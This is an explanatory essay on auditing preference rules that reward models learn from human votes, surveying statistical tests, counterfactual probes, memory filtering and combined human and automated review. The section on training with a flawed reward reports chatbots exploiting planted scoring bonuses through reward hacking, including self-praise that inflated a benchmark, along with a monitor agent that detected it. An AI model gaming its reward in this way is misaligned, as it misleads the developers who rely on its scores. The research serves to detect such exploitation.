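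Geoffrey Webb's *Discovering Significant Patterns* (2007), a paper on data mining, describes two ways to control this risk. One is to correct for every pattern the software could have found. The other is to search one part of the data for patterns, test only the promising ones on the rest, and correct for that smaller number. If 20 of 400 rules are promising, the pass mark on 100 new comparisons is 65 instead of 69. Webb also showed that standard pattern-finding software reports many patterns even in random data.

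Findeis and colleagues used a similar two-stage plan to search for biases. They picked out rules by hand, then tested them on more than 13,000 comparisons. They greyed out scores based on fewer than 50 comparisons instead of applying a formal correction.

A correction for testing many rules only guards against rules that fit the data by luck. On Chatbot Arena, the verbosity rule would pass this correction even if the software had tested a billion rules, but passing doesn't establish that a chatbot should give longer answers.

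### Checking the wording

When software finds a numerical pattern first and describes it afterwards, the description may be wrong even if the pattern is real. Movva and colleagues check GPT-5's descriptions of their features with a fidelity test:

1. Software picks 300 random held-out comparisons in which the feature is active.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the description and decides which answer fits it better. It records +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for neither.
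3. Software calculates the correlation between these ratings and the feature's actual values. It keeps the description if the correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The test is fairly easy to pass, because a weak correlation can be statistically significant. With 300 comparisons and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. A description with that correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions a starting point and recommend reading comparisons with a range of feature values.

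The test also leaves out comparisons in which the feature is inactive, so it could pass a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to smiling-face emojis but its description is "uses emojis". The description would fit the 300 comparisons well, but the test would not include answers with flag or heart emojis, which match the description but don't activate the feature.

### Changing one thing at a time

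A counterfactual probe tests whether a feature causes a system's preference, which neither predictive accuracy nor a faithful description shows. It changes that feature, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the preference changes. To test for a bias towards length, a developer could pad an answer without adding information and see whether the reward model's score rises. This would show whether the reward model rewards padding, but only new votes could show whether people like it.

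Changing only one thing is hard, since a shorter answer may also lose a useful example. *MemHarness* (2026), which studies memory in AI agents, includes a prompt for writing such probes that tells a language model to change a single fact so that a stored memory no longer applies, while keeping the style and length the same. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) varies how strongly a probe draws attention to the misleading feature, using five levels that start with a natural request. A system might ignore an irrelevant memory at the lowest level but act on it when a request mentions something related.

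*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to decide whether an assistant should store a memory at all. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant removes all the beef dishes from its suggestions.

The method writes three requests for each memory. The memory should help with one of them and make no difference to another. The third includes a change, such as a different person or purpose, that makes the memory risky to use. A language model answers each request with and without the memory. A judge that can't see the memory picks the better answer, and a separate auditor decides whether the memory caused the difference. Each request then gets a score:

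| Request | Memory helped | Memory was used unnecessarily | Memory caused a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Risky | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The assistant stores the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, another judge decides. For example, a memory that scores +1, 0 and −1.5 averages −0.17, so the assistant rejects it. If the risky request had not triggered the problem, the third score would have been 0 and the assistant would have stored the memory.

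Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,079 memories that users had marked to be stored or not. It was right 75.2% of the time, but storing everything would have been right 72.2% of the time. It rejected 118 of the 300 unwanted memories (39%) and 86 of the 779 wanted ones (11%). MemoryBank, an older method that doesn't use probes, rejected 70% of the unwanted memories but also 34% of the wanted ones.

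The method caught over half of the memories that were false or out of date. It did worst on memories that an assistant would apply in the wrong context, catching only four of 31. These memories are the most similar to over-broad rules. The overall detection rate stayed between 37% and 40% in all 27 versions of the scores in the table. The method probably missed memories mainly because the risky requests often failed to provoke a mistake. Among the unwanted memories that it stored, the average score on the risky request was slightly positive.

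Qwen3.8-Max generated the conversations behind the memories and was also used for every role in the test. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it in those roles, the detection rate appears to have risen to about 55%, with a false-alarm rate of about 13%, based on the published figures. A stronger model therefore helps, but it still missed nearly half of the unwanted memories.

Missing a context error can lead to harm. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) studied corrections that AI agents had stored from earlier tasks. When the software offered them in situations that didn't match the original ones, each correction led to an average of 0.17 harmful changes in the agent's actions, compared with 0.03 when the situations matched. The corrections were sound in both cases.

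### Flagging what the data leave open

Someone has to think of a counterfactual probe before software can run it. Uncertainty methods instead look for inputs where the recorded choices don't determine what the system should prefer.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to infer the goal behind a language model's training. They collect pairs of texts, one from a model trained to avoid toxic language and the other from the original model. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features, R = θ · φ, where φ is the features and θ is their weights. Many sets of weights fit the pairs, so the method keeps a probability distribution over them instead of choosing one:

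P(θ | pairs) ∝ P(pairs | θ) × P(θ)

This calculation extends the comparison of "prefers short replies" with "prefers short replies about code" to every possible set of weights. Those two rules agree about code but not about a medical question, so an uncertainty method would flag the medical question, though it couldn't determine which rule is right.

Bou and colleagues tested the flags by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The spread of possible rewards separated the resulting texts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. A toxicity classifier's score did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58. The spread also correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data, but this is partly because unusually large feature values automatically increase the spread in a weighted sum.

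An inferred reward can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. The distribution became much narrower when Bou and colleagues updated it over five rounds of data than with a single round, but it identified the less toxic model's text in 75.2% of pairs, compared with 76.0% after the single round.

The method may also fail to flag shortcuts that a reward model has already learned. Bou and colleagues expect a model that relies on an irrelevant keyword to be overconfident when the keyword appears, so the method would be least likely to flag those inputs. And if none of the features represents whether an answer is correct, no set of weights can account for correctness, and they may all produce the same wrong judgment. The experiments used fairly small models, relied on a toxicity classifier for the reference answers, and produced no readable rules.

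### Training on the reward

A reward may fit the recorded choices and still have a flaw that a model exploits during training. In a behavioural test, researchers look for such flaws by training a model on the reward and examining what it does. When Bou and colleagues did this with the reward inferred from their first round of data, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by saying almost nothing. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds became about as non-toxic as one trained on the true reward, and their answers made sense.

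Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliably training exposes a flaw in the scoring. In rubric-based training, a language model scores answers against written criteria, much as AutoRule's checking model applies learned rules. The researchers planted a flaw by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature (certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format). They recorded each answer's score without the bonus, so they could see when training was increasing the bonus instead of improving the chatbot's answers.

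Wang and colleagues tried each of the four flaws on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and the other about health. The chatbot exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A test that stopped after 100 steps would have exposed the flaw in two of the eight runs, and a 200-step test would have exposed it in three. The researchers suggest that in the two runs without exploitation, the chatbot rarely produced the rewarded feature and so had little chance to discover the bonus. The flaw was present in those runs too, so a test that finds no exploitation doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

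The chatbot tended to discover a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers. Complete answers tend to be longer, so length is probably one such feature, and a chatbot might exploit a rule favouring long answers quite early.

Exploitation can also be hard to see in benchmark results. The chatbot trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the one trained without a planted flaw. But the self-praising chatbot scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the flawed version.

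Outside an experiment, developers don't have a score without the flaw to compare against. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs, using only the tasks, grading criteria, answers and visible scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when exploitation began was off by an average of 20 training steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Because exploitation occurred in every run, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

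### Errors of automated judges

Most of these tests rely on a language model to interpret a rule or compare answers. A rule's accuracy score therefore depends on how that model interprets the rule, as with GPT-4o-mini's reading of "overly lengthy".

Random mistakes by a judge make a good rule look less accurate than it is. If people follow a rule 80% of the time, but the judge misidentifies the answer the rule favours in one comparison out of six, the measured accuracy will be 70%. Systematic mistakes can do more harm because they can make a wrong rule look good. For example, if voters like confident answers and a language model mislabels confident answers as honest, it may write the rule "prefers honest answers". If the same model then tests the rule, it will count votes for confident answers as support.

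This kind of error is harder to notice when the same or closely related models write and test the rules. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for every step of their search for biases, and the writer and checker in the fidelity test are both from the GPT-5 family. A model from another developer might not make the same mistake, though models trained on similar data can share errors.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often automated judges disagree with people. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's personal memories. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe typical conversations.

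| Who or what chose | Share choosing the memory-based answer | Agreement with participants' strong preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork, a reward model | 81.1% | 52.9% |

The judge agreed with participants in 58.1% of the 291 comparisons. Always choosing the answer without memories would have agreed with them 55.0% of the time, and with this many comparisons, the difference is too small to show that the judge did better. Giving the judge explicit criteria, such as whether an answer made unjustified assumptions about the user, raised its agreement only to 59.6%.

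The system that reached 72.8% used similar criteria but learned from people's choices how much each one mattered. This suggests that the judge did poorly in large part because it weighed the criteria badly. Participants also cared about more than memory use, since the number of headings and the length of the answer had the most weight.

Skywork favoured the memory-based answers only when it could see the participant's memories. Without them, its agreement with participants was 58.8%. A judge that can see a learned rule may similarly favour answers that follow it, even if the user wouldn't. Hiding the rule from the judge, as ConMem hides the memory, should reduce this risk, but the judge may still disagree with the user about which answer is better.

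## Which errors do people catch, which do tests catch, and how can the two be combined?

When a person and an automated test disagree about a rule, either may be wrong. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from intensive care, where the rules were about deaths, not preferences. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues derived 126 rules from the records of 24,508 patients in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019). Each rule described a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low consciousness score.

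Fifteen clinicians estimated whether belonging to each group raised or lowered a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They didn't see the actual death rates, and they took an average of 41 minutes for the whole list, or about 20 seconds per rule. On the whole, patients in the groups they rated as riskier did die more often. The researchers then examined the 12 rules with the largest disagreements between the clinicians and the data:

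- Three rules exposed problems with the records. In one case, the database gave the lowest possible consciousness score to patients with a breathing tube, because nobody could test their responses. The clinicians took the score to mean that these patients were gravely ill, but only 19% of patients with a tube died, compared with 28% of those who had a low score and no tube. In the other two cases, a measure of blood oxygen was really revealing who had a tube.
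- Six rules seemed to expose the clinicians' own mistakes. They overestimated the danger of old age in two and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin levels in four.
- Three rules had no clear explanation.

A developer would therefore have thrown out several sound rules by always following the clinicians, or kept three misleading ones by always following the data.

Gennatas and colleagues also removed the most disputed rules. This made predictions worse for held-out patients from the same records, but better for the same patients after the database had been recoded and for new patients from the following four years. Testing only on held-out data from the original source would have missed the benefit of the clinicians' review. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse again.

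There doesn't seem to be a similar comparison for preference rules. In older work on data mining, people and software assessed the same rules, but for how interesting they were, not whether they were correct. In *Comparison between Objective Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (2004), a medical expert rated rules about hepatitis, and some automated measures predicted the ratings to some extent. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken point out in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (2005) that such measures only estimate a subjective quality. In *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice* (2016), two analysts at the supermarket chain Intermarché judged rankings of rules about shopping without knowing which measure had produced each ranking. An expert can find a false rule very interesting, so none of these studies shows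 how often people or software catch errors.

### People and tests on each kind of error

The comparison below therefore combines results from different studies. Each cell states whether it rests on an experiment or on inference.

| Kind of wrong rule | People | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rule | Weak, because readers tend to overlook small samples (experiment on film rules) | Strong, given enough held-out data (mathematics, and experiments on preference rules) |
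| Over-broad rule | Good if they know where the rule stops holding (experiment on medical rules, inference for preferences) | Weak on data from the same source, better on new sources or people (experiments on medical and preference rules) |
| Unwanted rule | Probably the best judges, but nobody knows their detection rate (inference from one case) | Useless if they only measure prediction, useful if someone has already defined bad behaviour (inference from the same case) |
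| Misapplied rule | Weak if they see only the text (inference) | Strong if they run the model that will apply the rule (experiment on preference rules) |

Software should check for rules that match people's preferences only by chance. It can calculate how likely nine matches out of 12 would be by luck, whereas knowing the user or the subject helps only if the rule is obviously absurd. People still have to decide how strict the test should be, since a strict test also discards sound rules with little data behind them.

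**Over-broad rules** are harder to assign to either people or tests. A test can find them if the developer has data from a second source. In the bias study by Findeis and colleagues, a rule favouring answers that put neutrality ahead of information had an accuracy of 58.0% on PRISM but 40.8% on Chatbot Arena. Anyone who learned the rule from PRISM and applied it to Chatbot Arena would have disagreed with most voters there.

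Software can also check whether a rule holds for different people. In the Community Alignment data, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The rule "prefers lists" therefore fits the dataset as a whole but is wrong for nearly a fifth of its annotators. Software could detect this because the records showed who made each choice. When the data come from one source and one kind of situation, people need outside knowledge or new choices to find where a rule stops holding.

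Unwanted rules pass predictive tests because they accurately describe the data. Someone has to decide what the system should do, but they can decide in advance and write the decision into a test.

**Misapplied rules** have to be caught by testing the model's behaviour, because the text of the rule is correct, as it was when GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to follow GPT-4o's rules. But someone still has to say what the rule means. Suppose a developer wants "overly lengthy" to mean padded, and the model takes it to mean longer. Software can list the model's choices, but a person has to notice that they are wrong.

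A model that generally agrees with people may still make such misreadings. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of research on computer-generated text, found that language models' ratings of overall quality had moderately high correlations with people's. For narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, the median correlation was about 0.4 or lower. Of 433 papers that used both human and model judges, only 254 explicitly compared them. The narrower criteria were not learned rules, but learned rules are also narrow, so each one probably needs its own check.

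### The refusals in LMArena

LMArena voters' dislike of refusals is the clearest example of an unwanted rule, and it shows how software and people can each do part of an audit. Software found and described the pattern. Refusals featured in 16% of the comparisons and changed an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature, so by the standards of a predictive test this was the best rule on the list.

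Movva and colleagues then read some of the comparisons. Where the feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, and the voter had chosen the other, which was often unsafe. They judged that a chatbot should not learn this preference. Swapping the labels on these comparisons raised their reward model's safety score by 37 percentage points.

Reading the examples probably mattered as much as reading the rule. "Refuses user's request" also covers refusals to answer harmless questions, which voters can reasonably dislike. Swapping the labels on every refusal could have taught the reward model to favour needless refusals. The researchers changed only the strongest cases, which were also the kind they had read.

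The safety test could also have revealed the problem. Before the swap, the reward model did worse on the test than guessing would, which would have alerted any developer who ran it. The test could detect the problem because its designers had already decided which answers were unsafe. However, the developer couldn't have worked out from the score alone which votes to change. The readable rule pointed to a likely cause, and the safety test confirmed that removing that cause helped.

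The case still doesn't show how often human reviewers catch bad rules. The researchers who judged the preference unsafe had built the method themselves, and the rule was extreme, so the case is weak evidence of whether an ordinary reviewer would object to a milder rule halfway down a long list.

The decision also affected chatbot rankings. When Movva and colleagues swapped the same labels in the votes behind those rankings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A 50-point lead means that a model should win about 57% of its comparisons. Deciding which votes to disregard can therefore change which model looks best, which is a good reason to involve more than one person.

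### The 400 candidate rules

In their search for biases, Findeis and colleagues instead had people pick out suspicious rules between two rounds of automated tests. Only the rules people picked from the 400 candidates went on to the second round, which used 13,253 comparisons from three datasets.

Human review added a judgement that the software's figures could not provide. A preference for correct answers and a preference for numbered lists might have the same accuracy, but only the second looks like a bias. However, the researchers concentrated on rules whose figures showed high accuracy or limited coverage, so their choices were not independent of the first round of tests. They probably paid less attention to rules with middling scores.

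The final test measured how well the chosen rules predicted votes. For example, the rule favouring numbered lists was right in 73.4% of the AlpacaEval comparisons it covered, 71.6% on PRISM and 62.3% on Chatbot Arena. The AlpacaEval result is especially useful because the model had not used that dataset to write the rules.

But the final test couldn't show whether the researchers had chosen well. If they overlooked a harmful rule among the 400, they never tested it on the 13,253 comparisons. High accuracy would also have made a harmless rule look like a more serious bias if they had picked one by mistake. Nobody appears to have repeated the selection with other readers or with errors planted in the list.

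A developer who copies this workflow could have a second person check a random sample of the discarded rules. If the first reader discarded 380 rules and 20 of them were harmful, a sample of 50 would miss all 20 about 6% of the time. Finding no problems in the sample therefore makes a large number of errors unlikely, but it can't rule out a dozen. The check also assumes that the second reader would recognise a harmful rule, and both readers may overlook the same kinds of problem.

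### Two checks that miss 30% and 40%

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of wrong rules and an automated test misses 40%. If the developer drops any rule that either rejects, a wrong rule stays in the list only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, this happens to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of wrong rules. Out of 20 wrong rules, an average of 2.4 would remain, compared with six after human review alone.

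The drawback is that more sound rules are lost. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, or 72 of the 380 sound rules, compared with 38 for the reviewer alone. Adding the test therefore removes 3.6 more wrong rules but also 34 more sound ones, which is more than nine sound rules lost for each extra wrong rule caught. Dropping only the rules that both checks reject would lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, but 58% of the wrong rules would remain.

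A compromise is to investigate disagreements, as Gennatas and colleagues did. In this example, the two checks would disagree on about 78 rules, of which nine would be wrong. Investigating each disagreement for ten minutes would take another 13 hours, about as long as the original review.

The 12% figure depends on the misses being independent. In general,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

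- m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates.
- ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if the same rules tend to fool both checks.

| Correlation | Wrong rules that both miss | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 6.0 |

In the bottom row, the test catches nothing that the reviewer would have missed, but it may still reject sound rules.

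The correlation depends partly on which errors are in the list. In both of these invented lists, the test misses eight of 20 wrong rules and the reviewer misses six:

| Wrong rules in the list | Missed by the test | Missed by the reviewer | Expected to escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chance rules, 10 unwanted rules | 8 unwanted | 5 chance, 1 unwanted | 0.8 of 20 (4%) |
| 10 chance rules, 10 over-broad rules | 8 over-broad | 6 over-broad | 4.8 of 20 (24%) |

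The last column assumes that misses are independent within each kind. The two checks work well together on the first list because they tend to miss errors in different rules. On the second list, both often miss over-broad rules, perhaps because both are limited to the data that the rules came from. A developer couldn't tell which situation they were in from the two overall miss rates alone.

Errors also become correlated when one check influences the other. A reviewer who sees that a rule passed its test may read it less critically, so it is safer to collect their opinion before showing them the result, as was done with the clinicians in the intensive-care study. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so adding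 a second model to a review may help less than its own miss rate suggests.

### What should people check first?

The simplest way to combine the two is to filter the list with software and have people review what remains. This makes sense for chance rules, since a reviewer needn't spend two minutes reading a rule that only one comparison supports. In the example with 400 rules, the test would leave 350 for the reviewer, eight of them wrong. This would save the reviewer 100 minutes, but it would also lower the share of wrong rules from 5% to 2.3%, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The remaining errors would be the kinds that software can't detect, so the reviewer's instructions should concentrate on those.

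If time is short, people can begin with the cases where the software is least confident. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled software changes and marked some labels as low-confidence. Human reviewers removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels (82%), compared with roughly 4% of the agent's labels overall. The two sets of reviews differed in other ways, and the labels were not preference rules, but the gap is very large. *AURA* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference data. It estimates how likely a language model's choice between two answers is to match a person's, and uses that estimate to direct a limited amount of human review.

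How uncertain the software is about a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule is unwanted. For example, it had strong evidence that LMArena voters disliked refusals. A developer should therefore also consider how much harm a wrong rule could do. Suppose one rule has a 20% chance of being wrong and affects 100 answers a month, while another has a 2% chance and affects 10,000. If the harm per answer is the same, the developer should review the second rule first, because its expected number of bad answers is 200 a month, compared with 20 for the first. Rules about medical advice or toxic requests should be reviewed earlier even if they affect few answers.

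Random checks are a safeguard against confident mistakes. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine them with a confidence threshold. People review every decision below the threshold and a random share of those above it. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises, so people review more. When a review below the threshold finds one, it falls slightly. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, α, and the method guarantees that

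|share of errors that escape − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / n

- η sets how far the threshold moves after each error.
- γ is the chance of a random check above the threshold.
- n is the expected number of errors.

The guarantee holds even if the software's confidence scores are inaccurate, but it is useful only when there are many errors. If η and γ are both 0.1, the right-hand side is 20/n. With 2,000 errors, the escaped share is within one percentage point of the target. With the 20 wrong rules in the invented list, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The method is therefore better suited to checking how a model applies rules, which may involve thousands of decisions a day, than to approving the list itself.

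Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on tasks that included screening chatbot answers for safety and labelling news articles. The share of errors that escaped was mostly close to the target, but it was slightly too high for two of the three methods on prompts that people had disguised to get past automated judges. The theory assumes that the human auditor is always right. If 10% of errors escape review and the auditor misses 30% of the others, 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37% get through.

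Gao and colleagues' method estimates an average from as few human labels as possible. It sends people the cases where their answers are hardest to predict, then corrects for the bias this selection introduces. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow an average to a range ten percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. A developer could use it to estimate how often a model applies a rule as people would, and could stop collecting labels once the estimate was precise enough. It wouldn't identify which rules in a list are wrong, because the average can be high even when a few rules are very bad.

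*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) finds that a language model's high accuracy at judging answers doesn't guarantee that it will save people work. If 5% of the rules in a list are wrong, a model that approves every rule is 95% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones. A developer choosing an automated checker therefore needs to know both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

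### Planting errors and arguing against rules

A developer can measure how often human reviewers catch wrong rules and how often they reject sound ones by planting known-wrong rules in a list that also contains rules someone has established are sound. A small number of planted rules gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Catching 35 out of 50 narrows the range to about 55% to 82%, but reading 50 extra rules takes another 100 minutes.

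The planted rules have to resemble the real errors, because if they are mostly nonsense, the reviewer's score will be too high. The developer can easily make chance rules by running the rule-learning software on shuffled votes. To make an over-broad rule, the developer can take a rule known to hold only for code and delete "about code". A misapplied rule needs a mismatch between its text and the choices the system makes. Unwanted rules are the hardest to make, because the developer first needs people to agree that the system shouldn't follow them. The developer also has to remove all the planted rules before the system uses the list.

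Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, because errors would be less rare. In image searches, bursts of frequent targets made searchers more alert but also led to more false alarms, which might happen here too.

A language model could also argue against each rule before the reviewer decides. For "prefers short replies", it might suggest the alternative "prefers short replies about code" and a medical question on which the two rules would differ. This would help most with over-broad rules, because reviewers mainly struggle to think of the right case. It would help little with a rule that fits the data only by chance, since a count is a more reliable check than an argument.

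The expected benefit of having a model criticise rules is an inference, and there are two reasons for caution. First, a model may miss the same exceptions when criticising a rule as it did when writing it, so a different model is a better choice. Second, a fluent model can find something to say against any rule. If it argues as well against sound rules as against wrong ones, reviewers will reject more of both, and the developer may mistake their suspicion for better judgement. Asking the model for a specific case that the reviewer can check should limit this problem, because errors in a persuasive paragraph can be hard to spot, whereas a user can say which of two answers they prefer.
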